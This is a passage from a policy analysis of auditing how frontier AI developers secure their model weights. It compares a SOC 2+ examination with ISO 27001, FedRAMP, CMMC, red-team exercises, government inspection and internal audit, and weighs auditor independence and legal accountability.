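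Northmere's examination might meet that definition. California already requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. If the framework promises specific protections for weights, the controls behind them are arguably necessary for compliance, and the accounting firm that examines them would have to register. The firm probably would not have to register if it examined only measures that the developer had never promised anyone.

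The law lets a licensed accounting firm meet the requirements for report contents and independence by following the AICPA's attestation standards and code of conduct and the state's accountancy law, as long as its report addresses the required subjects. Other auditors have to follow a prescribed list of report contents and independence rules. For example, they may not audit a system they helped to build, or assign someone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the developer in the previous twelve months. All registered auditors, including accountants, have to keep the documents behind their results for at least ten years.

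The law does not require developers to commission an audit of their weights. According to a California Assembly analysis, an earlier version also did not mandate audits or prescribe how to do them. The state must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

A second law, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lists as enacted on the same day, sets up a voluntary scheme in which independent verification organizations assess AI systems. According to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, these organizations must have suitable expertise and credible methods, and working groups will help identify safety standards. The scheme starts in January 2027. If a working group took up weight security, California could get the public criteria that Northmere lacked.

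### Europe, customers and insurers

The EU's code of practice calls for independent reviews of a developer's security, alongside other checks such as attack exercises. If the criteria for a SOC 2+ report copied the code's measures for weights, the report could serve as one of those reviews. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, would still decide whether the developer had met its security goal. The auditor could tell the office that the register of storage locations was complete and that staff had reviewed access every six months, but not that a criminal group would fail to steal the weights.

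A large customer that already asks for a SOC 2 report would accept a SOC 2+ report instead, since it contains everything in the ordinary one. The added material matters most to a cloud company that hosts the developer's models or a government department that depends on them. They could use the report to decide whether to sign a contract. They could also write the report's criteria into the contract, so that a qualified opinion would give them the right to demand fixes or end the contract.

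Insurers care whether a client's description of its controls is true. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a cyber policy, alleging that the client, an electronics manufacturer, had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication. The two sides then agreed to cancel it. A description that an auditor has tested would reduce the risk of such disputes. The insurer could not use it to set a premium, because insurers estimate the chance of a loss largely from past claims, and thefts of frontier weights have produced almost none. An insurer might therefore make a SOC 2+ report a condition of cover and set a low limit on payouts.

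### Other ways to check the protection of weights

The table compares the SOC 2+ examination Northmere bought with several other methods that a developer, or a government wanting assurance, could choose.

| Method | Who sets the bar | Who checks | What they test | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2+ on weights | The developer, until an outside body publishes criteria | An accounting firm that the developer picks and pays | Whether listed controls worked over a period | Usually only that a report exists |
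| ISO 27001 | An international standard, though the company selects the controls | An accredited certifier that the company picks and pays | Whether the company manages its security risks systematically | A certificate and its scope |
| FedRAMP | The US government, largely from NIST SP 800-53 | An accredited assessor, usually paid by the company, and then a federal agency | Controls on a cloud service, including attack tests | A listing of approved services |
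| CMMC, for defence contractors | The Pentagon, from NIST's requirements | Accredited assessors, or government staff at the top level | Protection of sensitive government information | Very little |
| Red-team exercise with a published summary | The developer and the team agree the rules | Hired attackers | Whether this team could reach the weights in the time allowed | Whatever the developer publishes |
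| Government inspection | The government, using classified threat information | Officials | Whatever their legal powers allow, including mock attacks | Perhaps a bare result |
| Internal audit | Management and the board | Employees | Anything, all year | Nothing |

ISO 27001 is the cheapest alternative for a developer that already holds the certificate, as OpenAI does for some of its products. The company assesses its risks, chooses controls and explains in writing why it has left out any of the standard's reference controls. A certifier checks that this process works, returns every year and renews the certificate every three years. Unlike a SOC 2+ report, the certificate is public, but it comes with no table of tests, so a reader could not learn from it whether 20 or 200 people can copy the weights.

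The government sets the requirements for FedRAMP and CMMC, so the company cannot lower them, which is an important advantage over Northmere's examination. Both would need a wider scope to cover weights. FedRAMP covers the cloud service that federal agencies use and, like a product SOC 2 report, leaves out the research cluster. CMMC protects information that belongs to or concerns the government, and a commercial model's weights would not ordinarily qualify. CMMC's top level adds requirements meant for state-backed hackers, and government staff carry out the assessment, so it is the closest existing template for an SL4 check.

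A red-team exercise only tests resistance to attack, and does so directly, whereas a FedRAMP assessment combines attack tests with many checks of controls. A red team might learn whether one route into the system worked in September, but it would learn very little about whether staff followed the approval rules in March. SOC 2+ has almost the opposite weakness, so it and red-teaming complement each other well, which is why Northmere included an attack exercise among its criteria.

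Government inspection could be the most rigorous alternative. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, defines the attackers that a nuclear power plant must be able to repel, keeps the details secret, and sends a mock attack force against each plant at least every three years. Inspectors could similarly test a developer's protection of its model weights against methods that foreign intelligence services use, which no accounting firm could do on its own.

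No government is known to run such inspections of AI developers. The nearest US equivalent is an order Trump signed on 2 June 2026. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes the order's main mechanism as a voluntary government review of certain frontier models before release. A review of what a model can do does not require anyone to visit the building where the weights are stored. To run inspections, officials would need a new mandate and enough engineers who understand both AI clusters and espionage.

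Internal auditors have the best access but the least independence. They can inspect any server on any day, and a developer can show them details it would never let an outsider copy. The accord relies on such a team for its second layer. But outsiders cannot see the team's work, and its members' careers depend on the company they are checking. An outside auditor would benefit from reading the team's reports early, since its members may already know where forgotten copies of the weights are.

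### The case for SOC 2+

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already undergo SOC 2 examinations, so they have staff who collect evidence and auditors who know part of their systems. In Northmere's examination, nine of the twelve added criteria shared at least part of a test with a standard criterion. Developers would save less work than this suggests, because their existing reports cover products. An auditor who has never seen the research cluster would have to start from scratch on it, and finding engineers who can attack the interfaces would also be new work.

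Supporters can also point out that auditors answer for their opinions. A state board can take away an accountant's licence, and a client can sue a careless firm. A security consultancy that writes a friendly review mainly risks its reputation and a contract claim. This accountability is a real advantage, but it protects the client more than the public. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a rubber importer's auditors were not liable for mere negligence to a lender that had relied on their work. Many US states still limit negligence claims by outsiders to readers whose reliance the auditor knew about or expected. Those readers would rarely include people harmed by a stolen model. An auditor who had followed the standards would also have a good defence after a theft, because a clean opinion does not guarantee that nobody will get in.

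The report format is perhaps the best argument for SOC 2+. It already has a place for the system's boundaries, each control, each test and each failure, details that a new inspection scheme would need years to settle. California's lawmakers were willing to accept accountants' reports in this form, and customers' security teams know how to read them. But the familiar format could also mislead a busy reader, who may see "SOC 2" on the cover, find no qualification on the first page, and assume that the company chose demanding criteria.

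### The case against, and some replies

The most common objection is that the company picks and pays its auditor. *What to Make of AIUC-1* compares this arrangement for the AIUC-1 certificate with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them, which the article says contributed to inflated ratings. Accounting firms also compete for repeat business. The objection applies equally to ISO certifiers, FedRAMP's usual assessors and hired attackers, so it is more a reason to change how developers hire auditors than to prefer those methods.

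Illinois's act bars a developer from making payment depend on the audit's result, and bars the developer and auditor from holding a financial interest in each other. But it doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year. For financial audits of US listed companies, a board committee of independent directors hires and pays the auditor, and the company must disclose when the auditor changes. The accord's signatories have already promised that an independent board committee will receive audit reports. They could also let that committee appoint the auditor, and publish the reason for every change of auditor.

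The second objection is that a SOC 2+ auditor attests that listed measures worked, while the public wants to know whether an attempt to steal the weights would fail. This is harder to answer than the first. Reporting the red team's results helps, but the auditor's opinion still doesn't predict whether a theft would fail, and neither do the alternatives. The auditor's list of measures is most useful against failures that can be found without a simulated attack, such as a developer not knowing how many copies of its weights exist.

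At SL4 and SL5, even auditors with security clearances and a secret annex of attack methods would not know enough to decide which security measures are sufficient. They would be checking measures that someone else had chosen, and only intelligence agencies can say which of last year's measures a rival state has since defeated. An official body should therefore set the requirements and run the mock attacks at those levels. Accountants could still do repetitive work, such as reconciling the year's copies of the weights with their approvals, and give the inspectors a list of any that did not match.
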